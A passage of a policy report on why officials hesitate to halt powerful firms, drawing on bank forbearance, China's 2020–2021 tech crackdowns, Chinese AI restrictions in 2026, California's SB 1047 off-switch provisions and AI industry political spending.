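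*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024), an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that examiners wait to downgrade a bank until the evidence is overwhelming because they expect the bank, and perhaps their own regional leaders, to challenge the decision. With large banks, they may warn of a downgrade several times instead of making it. The essay cites Silicon Valley Bank as a case where this delay lost valuable time. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

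### HSBC

In most of these cases supervisors could say they were unsure how financially weak the bank was. US prosecutors had no such doubt about the wrongdoing at HSBC, the British bank, which admitted in December 2012 that its weak controls had let drug cartels launder at least $881 million through it. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution, and HSBC paid about $1.9 billion. A conviction could have cost the bank its US license, which would have had much the same effect as a halt order.

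Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported in 2016 that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting HSBC and that senior officials had overruled it. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had warned the U.S. Treasury and the Federal Reserve that a prosecution could threaten financial stability. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in 2013 that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute.

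The probability of wrongdoing was about 100%, so the decision depended on the harm officials feared, which they probably overestimated. In 2014 two other large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and neither collapsed. But regulators had agreed in advance to let them keep operating, so the pleas show that the government could punish a giant bank without closing it, and are little evidence of what closing one would have done.

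### The case for waiting

The economists Alan Morrison and Lucy White defend forbearance, arguing that a regulator with a shaky reputation can do less harm by quietly keeping a weak bank open than by closing it. Depositors cannot inspect a bank, so they rely partly on the regulator that licensed it. If the regulator closes one bank, depositors learn that it licensed a bad one and may doubt the others it licensed. They might then withdraw their money from sound banks.

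There is also evidence that strict supervision has drawbacks. Early in the 2008 crisis, the examination schedule happened to assign stricter examiners to some banks and more lenient ones to others. Correia and colleagues compared similar banks in the two groups. Strict supervision closed failing banks about a year sooner and reduced the insurance fund's losses relative to those banks' assets by about 9%. It also reduced lending during a recession, including types of lending with relatively few defaults. The researchers conclude that some temporary forbearance can be the best policy in a crisis.

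These arguments justify some delays but not the pattern economists have found, because a panic is no more likely in the year before an election than in the year after. Governments that fear a panic can also take a bank over and keep it open, as they usually did in Brown and Dinç's sample. Quiet forbearance works only until depositors find out, and then the regulator's reputation suffers more than it would have from an early closure.

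### Are AI firms becoming too important to stop?

The US economy was already relying on AI investment in 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. The figure exaggerates the dependence, because the United States imports much of the equipment and some of the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Still, a president who saw it would be reluctant to frighten AI investors.

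Halting a lab could hurt other companies through the lab's debts and contracts. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put his company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If a halt order cut off the revenue meant to pay for those commitments, chipmakers, data-center builders and their lenders would suffer.

That same month OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. She soon retracted the remark, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, writing that the country had at least five major frontier-model companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place."

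If Sacks was right, halting one lab should be tolerable too. His argument fails when several labs' models share the same danger, because halting all of them would leave nobody to take over the work. The government would then be in a position similar to facing a whole sector of weak banks, which is when Brown and Dinç found officials most reluctant to act.

### Nvidia's chief executive, November 2026

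Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train frontier models, is a recent example of how closely a president may identify a company with the country. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), chief executive Jensen Huang stepped down on November 12, 2026, amid reports of alleged affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The article also reports that Huang later told Congress he had not believed she was a spy and did not believe he had given her confidential information.

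Nvidia's board at first ruled out Huang's return, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). On Sunday, November 22, President Trump wrote that he hoped the company would take Huang back, and it did so the next day. Nvidia announced that its board had heard from senior US officials and that what they said had made it confident that his return posed no national-security risk. Trump called Huang a "Great Patriot and National Treasure" and cited the attorney general's assurance that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

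The officials may well have been right about the risk. But they reassured the board while a committee of its independent directors was still investigating the suspected foreign intelligence effort, and the day before the vote, the president had announced the answer he wanted. A junior official would have found it hard to put doubts about Huang in writing.

Nobody had proposed halting Nvidia, so the episode is only indirect evidence about halt orders. The president's favor also had limits. During Huang's absence, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese access to rented American chips, and Trump said Nvidia's internal investigation of its compliance with export controls should continue. Fear of China can push officials to restrict a chipmaker's sales, but it is usually an argument for leniency toward a leading lab. Officials have mixed incentives even for chips, because the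 administration had negotiated a 25% share of the revenue from Nvidia's approved sales of one advanced processor to China.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Bank supervisors can use the capital ratio, though flawed, to judge when a bank is in trouble, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or deceive its overseers measure different things, and developers and officials can disagree about what score is too high. Several bills in Congress would set triggers for action. Experience with prompt corrective action suggests that who runs the tests and certifies the results will matter as much as the threshold, and that officials will also need permission to act on early signs.

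The best defense of forbearance is also weaker for AI. Closing a bank can make depositors at sound banks withdraw their money, but customers of one lab have no similar reason to leave when the government stops another lab's model. They may even gain from having switched labs early. A halt could still panic investors, who might wonder which lab was next, but a government can calm them by explaining precisely what was wrong with the model.

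Economists could estimate how much delays in closing banks cost because an insolvent bank eventually fails and leaves measurable losses. An official who lets a dangerous AI model keep running may avoid harm for years by luck, and observers would be unable to tell that luck from good judgment.

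## China's actions against Ant Group, Didi and online gaming, 2020–2021

Chinese officials who want to stop a large company have much less to fear from judges, legislators and voters than American officials do. Between November 2020 and April 2022, they stopped Ant Group from holding what would have been the world's largest share offering, barred the ride-hailing company Didi from signing up new customers, and froze licenses for new video games. The companies they hit hardest were all national champions. The losses were huge and eventually helped push Beijing to retreat, so such orders hurt an authoritarian government too, though it may recognize the damage later.

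### Ant Group's share offering

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran one of China's two main payment apps and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020, in an offering priced at $34.4 billion, according to IFR, a capital-markets news service. On November 2, four financial regulators summoned Ant's leaders, including Jack Ma, who controlled the company. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, and the Hong Kong exchange soon did the same.

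The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) states that the regulators' interview and a changed regulatory environment meant Ant might "no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing." It cites one article of the national securities regulator's measures on registering new shares and one of the exchange's own listing rules. The regulatory change was a draft set of rules for online lenders. BOFIT (2020), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reported that the draft would limit loan sizes and make platforms fund far more of their loans themselves. Ant kept only about 2% of its loans on its own books. It collected fees on the rest, and other institutions bore most of the losses if borrowers defaulted.

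China's securities regulator defended the suspension as a legal decision that protected investors, according to China Daily's *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse*. This defense is plausible, since anyone who bought shares on November 5 would have owned part of a business that the state was about to make much less profitable. But the regulator had approved the listing on October 21, when Ant's lending model was already well known. Three days later, Ma criticized the regulators in a speech in Shanghai and, as the trade news site Finextra reported, accused banks of a "pawn-shop mentality."

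Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who wrote *High Wire*, a book on how China regulates its technology companies, thinks both the danger and Ma's speech mattered. In *How China Regulates Tech*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), she said that Ant had called itself a technology company to escape financial licensing and had reached an estimated value of about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan Chase. In her account, financial regulators feared a bubble, and Ma's speech then led them to take the matter to the country's top leaders, who concluded that the whole sector was out of control. In July 2023 Ant bought back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion.

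### Didi's new customers

Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, listed in New York on June 30, 2021. On July 2 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review of the company, and two days later ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. People who already had the app could still order rides, but new users could not sign up until January 2023.

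The regulator published its reasons a year after opening the review, and Webster (2022) translated them into English in *Translation*. The regulator cited the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law as grounds for the review and accused Didi of 16 violations, such as collecting nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones. It fined the company 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the company's fine was more than 4% of its annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5%. The regulator also said that it had found activities that seriously affected national security, but it would not disclose them, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm the halt averted.

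The regulator's account suggests that the listing mattered more than the privacy violations. The regulator dated the violations back to June 2015 but opened its review two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York. Webster mentions reports that Didi had ignored official warnings to delay the listing, which would fit the regulator's complaint that the company had been "feigning compliance." The legal basis was also weak, because the review rules in force at the time dealt mainly with what operators of critical infrastructure bought. The regulator later rewrote them to cover foreign listings.

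Didi's investors lost much more than the amount of the fine. The company tried to move its listing to Hong Kong, but data-security problems blocked the move and its shares fell 44%, according to China Briefing's *How Did Didi Run Afoul of China’s Cybersecurity Regulators?*. When it left the New York exchange in June 2022, its shares were worth less than a fifth of their offer price.

### Children's games and new game licenses

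On August 30, 2021, the National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses video games, barred players under 18 from online games except from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. A revised law on the protection of minors, in force since June, required the government to regulate minors' playing hours. Officials said they wanted to prevent addiction. They probably also wanted more control over how children spent their time, since they had just banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects.

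The limit on minors' playing time cost Tencent, the largest game company, very little. In September 2021 minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China and 1.1% of players' spending. The licensing freeze hurt the industry more. The regulator approved no new games between late July 2021 and April 2022, and it never formally announced the freeze. Large publishers could keep earning money from old titles, but a small studio waiting for its first license had nothing to sell. The regulator approved only about 500 games in 2022, compared with about 1,400 in 2020, and the industry's domestic revenue fell by around 10% in 2022.

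### The bill and the retreat

Chinese technology giants lost $2 trillion in market value between their peak in early 2021 and March 2022, according to an excerpt from Zhang's book in ProMarket. Officials did not cause all of that loss. Technology shares had been unusually expensive in early 2021, the United States was threatening to remove Chinese companies from its exchanges, and China's property market was collapsing.

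The fall in Alibaba's shares is easier to attribute to the government. On Christmas Eve 2020, the competition regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating the company. The shares fell by more than 13% the next trading day, a loss of over $100 billion, Zhang told Hendrix. When the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion four months later, the shares rose 7% because investors had feared worse. Most of the harm to the company came from uncertainty about what the government would do next, which a regulator can create without proving anything.

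Investors also put less money into consumer internet companies. In a Project Syndicate interview, republished by The Strategist as *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang said that the crackdown had brought few benefits, if any, and seemed to have entrenched the large companies that regulators wanted to rein in. Some of the money went into "hard tech" such as chips, which Beijing favored, but Zhang thinks the crackdown also widened the gap between Chinese and American technology giants. Alibaba's workforce fell from about 255,000 in March 2022 to 235,000 a year later, although pandemic lockdowns and a weak economy also contributed.

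In March 2022, as share prices continued to fall, Vice Premier Liu He promised to finish the "rectification" of platform companies quickly and to support overseas listings. Hong Kong's technology index rose by more than a fifth in a day. Regulators took longer to finish their cases and did not fine Ant until July 2023. In February 2025, President Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma and other business leaders to a meeting in Beijing and encouraged them to expand.

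### Why Chinese regulation swings

Zhang attributes the swings to how information and orders move through the Chinese state. Regulators answer to the top leaders rather than to courts or voters. While the leaders favor an industry, a regulator who restrains it risks undermining their goals, so problems build up. Once the leaders signal displeasure, every agency wants to show loyalty, and several act against the industry at once. News of the damage reaches the top slowly and in distorted form, so the leaders realize late that they have gone too far and then reverse course sharply.

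In the official's rule, the leaders' signal changes b, the share of a halt's cost that the official answers for. Before the signal, b is high, so she does nothing. Afterwards, she may earn credit for being strict, which makes b negative and leads her to act on weak evidence, even though the danger to the public may not have changed.

Other scholars put more weight on elite politics. According to ProMarket, the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette pointed out that the inequality Beijing said it was fighting was not new. They suspected that the campaign's main purpose was to let officials "demonstrate their loyalty and competence" before the Communist Party's congress in October 2022. Liu's promise fits this explanation slightly less well because it came seven months before the congress, though the leaders may have wanted calmer markets by then. Zhang's account fits the timing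 better, but it could also fit almost any sequence of leniency and crackdown, so the real test is whether it can predict the next change in policy.

### The gaming rules of December 2023

On December 22, 2023, the games regulator published draft rules that would have banned rewards for daily logins and required limits on players' spending. Tencent's shares fell 12% that day and its rival NetEase's fell 25%, and the two companies together lost about $80 billion in value. The next day the regulator promised to study the industry's concerns, and within three days it approved 105 new games. In early January the party official who oversaw game publishing lost his post, and news reports linked his removal to the draft. Later that month the draft disappeared from the regulator's website without explanation.

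Beijing could bear an $80 billion loss, since it had tolerated losses about 25 times as large in 2021 and early 2022. But by late 2023 the leadership's priorities had changed and it wanted investors back. The regulator seems to have misjudged how much disruption its superiors would accept. Although no voter or judge was involved, an official apparently lost his job over a rule that frightened investors, and his successors will presumably be more careful.

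### Would Beijing halt an AI champion?

The crackdown suggests that China's top leaders could stop a leading AI company, probably within days, if they became convinced that its model was dangerous. No court blocked the orders against Ant and Didi, no legislature held hearings on the companies' behalf, and neither company dared to campaign against the orders.

But the ability to halt a firm is little evidence of willingness to do so, and these cases are weaker evidence of willingness than they look, because none of them stopped a company's existing business. The authorities blocked a share sale, new sign-ups and new products. Ant went on processing payments and lending, Didi's cars kept running, and people could still play licensed games. Ordering a lab to abandon a training run or withdraw a chatbot that millions of people use would go much further.

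Beijing acted against Ant after Ma had insulted the regulators in public, and against Didi after it had apparently defied them. Both companies seemed to be escaping the state's control, and Beijing might well be harsh with an AI lab that seemed to be doing the same. It would take much less offense at a lab that obeyed every instruction while building something dangerous.

AI is also far more important to Beijing than ride-hailing or games. A 2017 government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The state invests in the industry, collaborates on research and buys its products, as Zhang told the news site The Decoder, so a halt would also harm the government. Cheng (2025), a study of how China governs AI, found that local governments steer AI firms towards national goals with financial support rather than coercion. Zhang (2024) argued in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation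 of Artificial Intelligence* that the country's recent AI laws do more to help the industry than to protect the public.

### Restrictions on AI companies in 2026

The clearest recent halt on safety grounds involved robotaxis. On the evening of March 31, 2026, between 80 and 100 of Baidu's driverless cars lost contact with their servers and stopped in the middle of main roads in Wuhan. Other vehicles hit some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report published 100 days later. Baidu's service in the city stopped the next day, though it is unclear whether Baidu or the authorities decided to stop it. Most of the cars were still in parking lots in July.

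The government stopped issuing robotaxi permits nationwide. It resumed in July, after several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Momenta, a competitor of Baidu's, was one of the first companies to benefit, receiving a license to test in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*). So Beijing is willing to delay an AI industry it wants to succeed, at least for a few months and after a highly visible failure in a large city. As with games, it withheld new permits, which also penalized companies that had done nothing wrong.

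Chatbot makers have faced milder restrictions. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba removed user-built characters from their Doubao and Qwen chatbots in July 2026, just before new rules on humanlike AI took effect. The main chatbots stayed online. An analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies were also glad to spend less on features that made little money. By September, a national campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (Xinhua, 2026). The big chatbot services tightened their reviews of training data and output, and the regulator stressed that it also wanted AI to flourish.

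Beijing has been toughest where it feared losing AI technology to foreigners. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026). Officials also met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026).

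On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and immediately began requiring companies to register some transfers abroad. Part of the stated purpose was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers large models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten in capability. These criteria would include China's strongest models, so on paper the controls would give Beijing the power to stop a leading lab from releasing its best work abroad.

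The controls have been gentle in practice so far, evidently because the government did not want a repeat of 2021. Foreign customers can still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, which is how most of them would pay for a closed model anyway. Within a week of the announcement, two prominent developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and received permission to release open models and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) attributes the news to a social-media account with ties to state television. The account also assured AI companies that they could carry on business as usual.

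None of these measures stopped a leading Chinese lab from training a model or offering its main chatbot at home. That may be because the labs have obeyed, or because officials have quietly held back models that nobody outside has heard of. The lack of such a halt also matches what Zhang told Hendrix in 2024, that China would regulate AI laxly until something really bad happened. The Wuhan breakdown was a mild version of that, and it was hard to hide because the cars blocked main roads. A dangerous model inside a lab could be much harder for the leadership to notice. The University of Cologne's summary of Zhang's work, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, warns that by the time top policymakers grasp the full harm from AI, it may be too late to reverse it.

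## California's SB 1047 and the AI industry's political spending

American AI companies can campaign openly against a law that would let officials stop them, which Ant and Didi did not dare to do. In 2024 many of them fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest developers build an off switch and let the state's attorney general ask a court to halt a dangerous model. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York adopted weaker laws in 2025, and neither contains a specific power to stop a model. AI companies and their investors have since moved into election spending on a much larger scale, and they have lost most of the races where they spent the most.

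### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms," such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," according to the law blog Inside Global Tech, and write a safety protocol that stated the conditions for a shutdown. The developer also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

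A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had already downloaded. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, companies that rent out computing clusters also had to be able to cut off the resources a customer was using to train an advanced model.

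The state itself could halt a model only through a judge. The July 2024 version let the attorney general seek orders to modify a model, shut it down fully or delete it, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The final text dropped that list but still let the attorney general ask for an injunction. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

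Going through a court is slow, which is a drawback if a model is already doing damage. But it would have made a halt easier for a nervous official, because sharing responsibility with a judge lowers b in the official's rule.

### Lobbying and amendments

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier AI safety and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Meta and many academics worried that developers of open-weight models might be held responsible for what others did with models the developers could no longer control. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk." Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it.

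The bill also had well-known supporters. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, backed it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading labs.

Anthropic took a position in between. In July it asked for a long list of changes, and in August the legislature made several of them. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The attorney general could no longer seek fines for poor safety practices unless they had caused harm or created an imminent threat. A nine-member board replaced the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division, an agency that would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued safety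 standards, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

The company put its requests in writing, and the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, acknowledged taking some of them, which is unusually direct evidence of a lab influencing legislation. It is less clear whether that influence was bad. The changes made fines harder to impose before a disaster but kept the injunction, which is more useful than fines to someone who wants to stop a dangerous model.

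### Why Newsom said no

Newsom (2024) began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security," and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules that considered where a system was used and were based on evidence of what models could do. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California should leave national-security risks to the federal government.

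These reasons are not very consistent with each other. If the bill would have missed dangerous small models, the remedy was to broaden it, which the industry would have liked even less. The demand for evidence is more persuasive because tests of dangerous capabilities were crude in 2024, but the bill would have required developers to do more of them.

Newsom's veto message never mentions the off switch or the injunction, so the veto is poor evidence that he feared a power to halt models in particular. It is better evidence that he worried about losing the industry. A governor would have reason to worry about that even without lobbying, because if SB 1047 slowed the labs, California would lose much of the tax revenue and many of the jobs, whereas a catastrophe could happen anywhere. Wiener answered the fear that companies would leave by pointing out that the bill applied to anyone doing business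 in California, wherever they had their headquarters.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and to protect whistleblowers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not require developers to build an off switch or ban them from releasing a dangerous model. Wiener had left both provisions out of the new bill, so opponents did not need to lobby for their removal in 2025.

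In June 2025, New York lawmakers passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors agreed to replace most of the text with rules close to California's. The new text dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

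Both laws could indirectly help with a halt. An official with the power to act under another statute often lacks reliable information about the danger, and a report of a serious incident would give her some. The report would also make it harder for her to say later that she had not known.

### Lobbying in Washington

Federal lobbying by AI companies has grown quickly from a small base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double its earlier spending, and Anthropic almost tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the second quarter.

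Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. That is nearly as much as Google spent in six months. Much of Meta's lobbying probably concerns social media and children, so the totals are a poor measure of how hard each company lobbies on AI. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a similarly mixed total of $20 million in the first quarter for 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations.

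### The super PACs

The AI industry now spends much more on elections than on lobbying. Most of the election money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms.

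Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the group's aims as punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules.

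Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's gifts on elections. Even with this restriction, a company that pays for a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

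Meta has concentrated its political spending on the states, where legislators write most American AI law. It set up one political committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. By early 2026 it had reportedly committed about $65 million to state politics. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that committees on both sides of the regulation debate were spending on state races by the summer.

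By Gage's figures, committees that want safeguards or oppose the AI industry's influence accounted for $44.4 million of the federal political spending, compared with $27.9 million for committees that favor light rules, although people often describe the spending as the industry buying protection from regulation. A different tracker, in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats.

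### What the money won in 2026

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore kept a prominent author of AI legislation out of Congress but had not gotten an industry ally elected instead.

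The table shows other races in which the AI industry spent heavily. The figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from committees linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
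| Michigan, Senate | About $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from the pro-industry Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd, House | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
| Florida 25th, House | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First; $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won |
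| Colorado 8th, House | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |

A candidate's party predicts these results better than the source of the money does. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Public First's Democrats generally won while its Republicans generally lost. Wiener was one of the winners, taking the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was leaving. Two newer groups hostile to the industry's influence targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures.

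Leading the Future can still claim many victories because it spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks copied. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had won about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

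A super PAC of this kind gets much of its power from politicians' fear of it. In 2024 crypto groups spent about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, Sherrod Brown lost his seat, and other politicians took note. In 2026 the crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won. AI groups also lost some of their power to intimidate politicians that night. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and has promised to return in 2028. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act may care more about the $8.1 million spent against Bores than about a Senate race in South Carolina.

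### Moves between labs and government

Officials may also go easy on a company because they came from the industry or hope to work in it. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), joined Anthropic in 2025. In November 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army secretary. In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Michael Kratsios went from the data company Scale AI to run the White House science office.

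There seems to be no public count of such moves between the leading labs and the agencies that could halt them. The best statistical work concerns lobbyists in general. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a senator earned about 24% less after that senator left office, so clients were evidently paying for the connection as well as for expertise. That does not show that officials favor their future employers, and Agarwal and colleagues looked for such favoritism among bank examiners and did not find it. An agency that wants people who understand frontier models also has few places other than the labs to hire them from.

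### Does the money change decisions?

Campaign donations seem to buy access. In a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, telling some that the people attending were local constituents and others that they were campaign donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group was described as donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

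It is much harder to show that spending changes policy. Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, and companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a third-quarter jump in lobbying spending to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of tougher regulation, so regulation may be driving lobbying as much as lobbying is shaping regulation. The industry has also lost badly in Congress. Many technology companies supported a proposed ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

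Leading the Future did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so either ordinary lobbying or his own concern for the state's economy swayed him. The group had formed by the time Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, and it had named Bores as a target the month before she signed. But she also had an innocent reason to copy California, which was to spare companies two different sets of rules.

All this evidence concerns legislation. A bill takes months and involves many people, which gives a company time to find allies, and the legislators voting on it need money for their next campaign. A halt order may take a few days, and the official who signs it is usually an appointee, whom a super PAC cannot get voted out. A lab would need others to pressure her, as local politicians did for the thrift AmTrust.

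In the one clear test so far, political spending did not prevent government action against the spender. The Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order while Anthropic was lobbying at a record rate that quarter. Lobbying may still have softened or shortened the order, and Anthropic's gifts to a group that many in the administration's camp disliked could conceivably have hurt the company.

Donations to the president's side might matter more. In 2025 the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, and in June 2026 the administration sent OpenAI a request, whereas it had sent Anthropic an order. Favoritism toward a donor could explain this, but so could a real difference in how dangerous the models seemed, and no public evidence connects the donation to the decision. Federal lobbying reports would not settle the question, because they list the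 subjects a company raised and the agencies it contacted, but not what it asked for. If a lab talked an official out of a halt order, the reports would contain almost no evidence of it.

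## Regulators that stopped US AI products: Italy and California

Regulators in Italy and California have stopped American AI products despite the companies' wealth and political connections. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. All three orders were narrow, and none stopped a company from training a model. The European Commission now has direct power over frontier models, but using it could start a fight with Washington.

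### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

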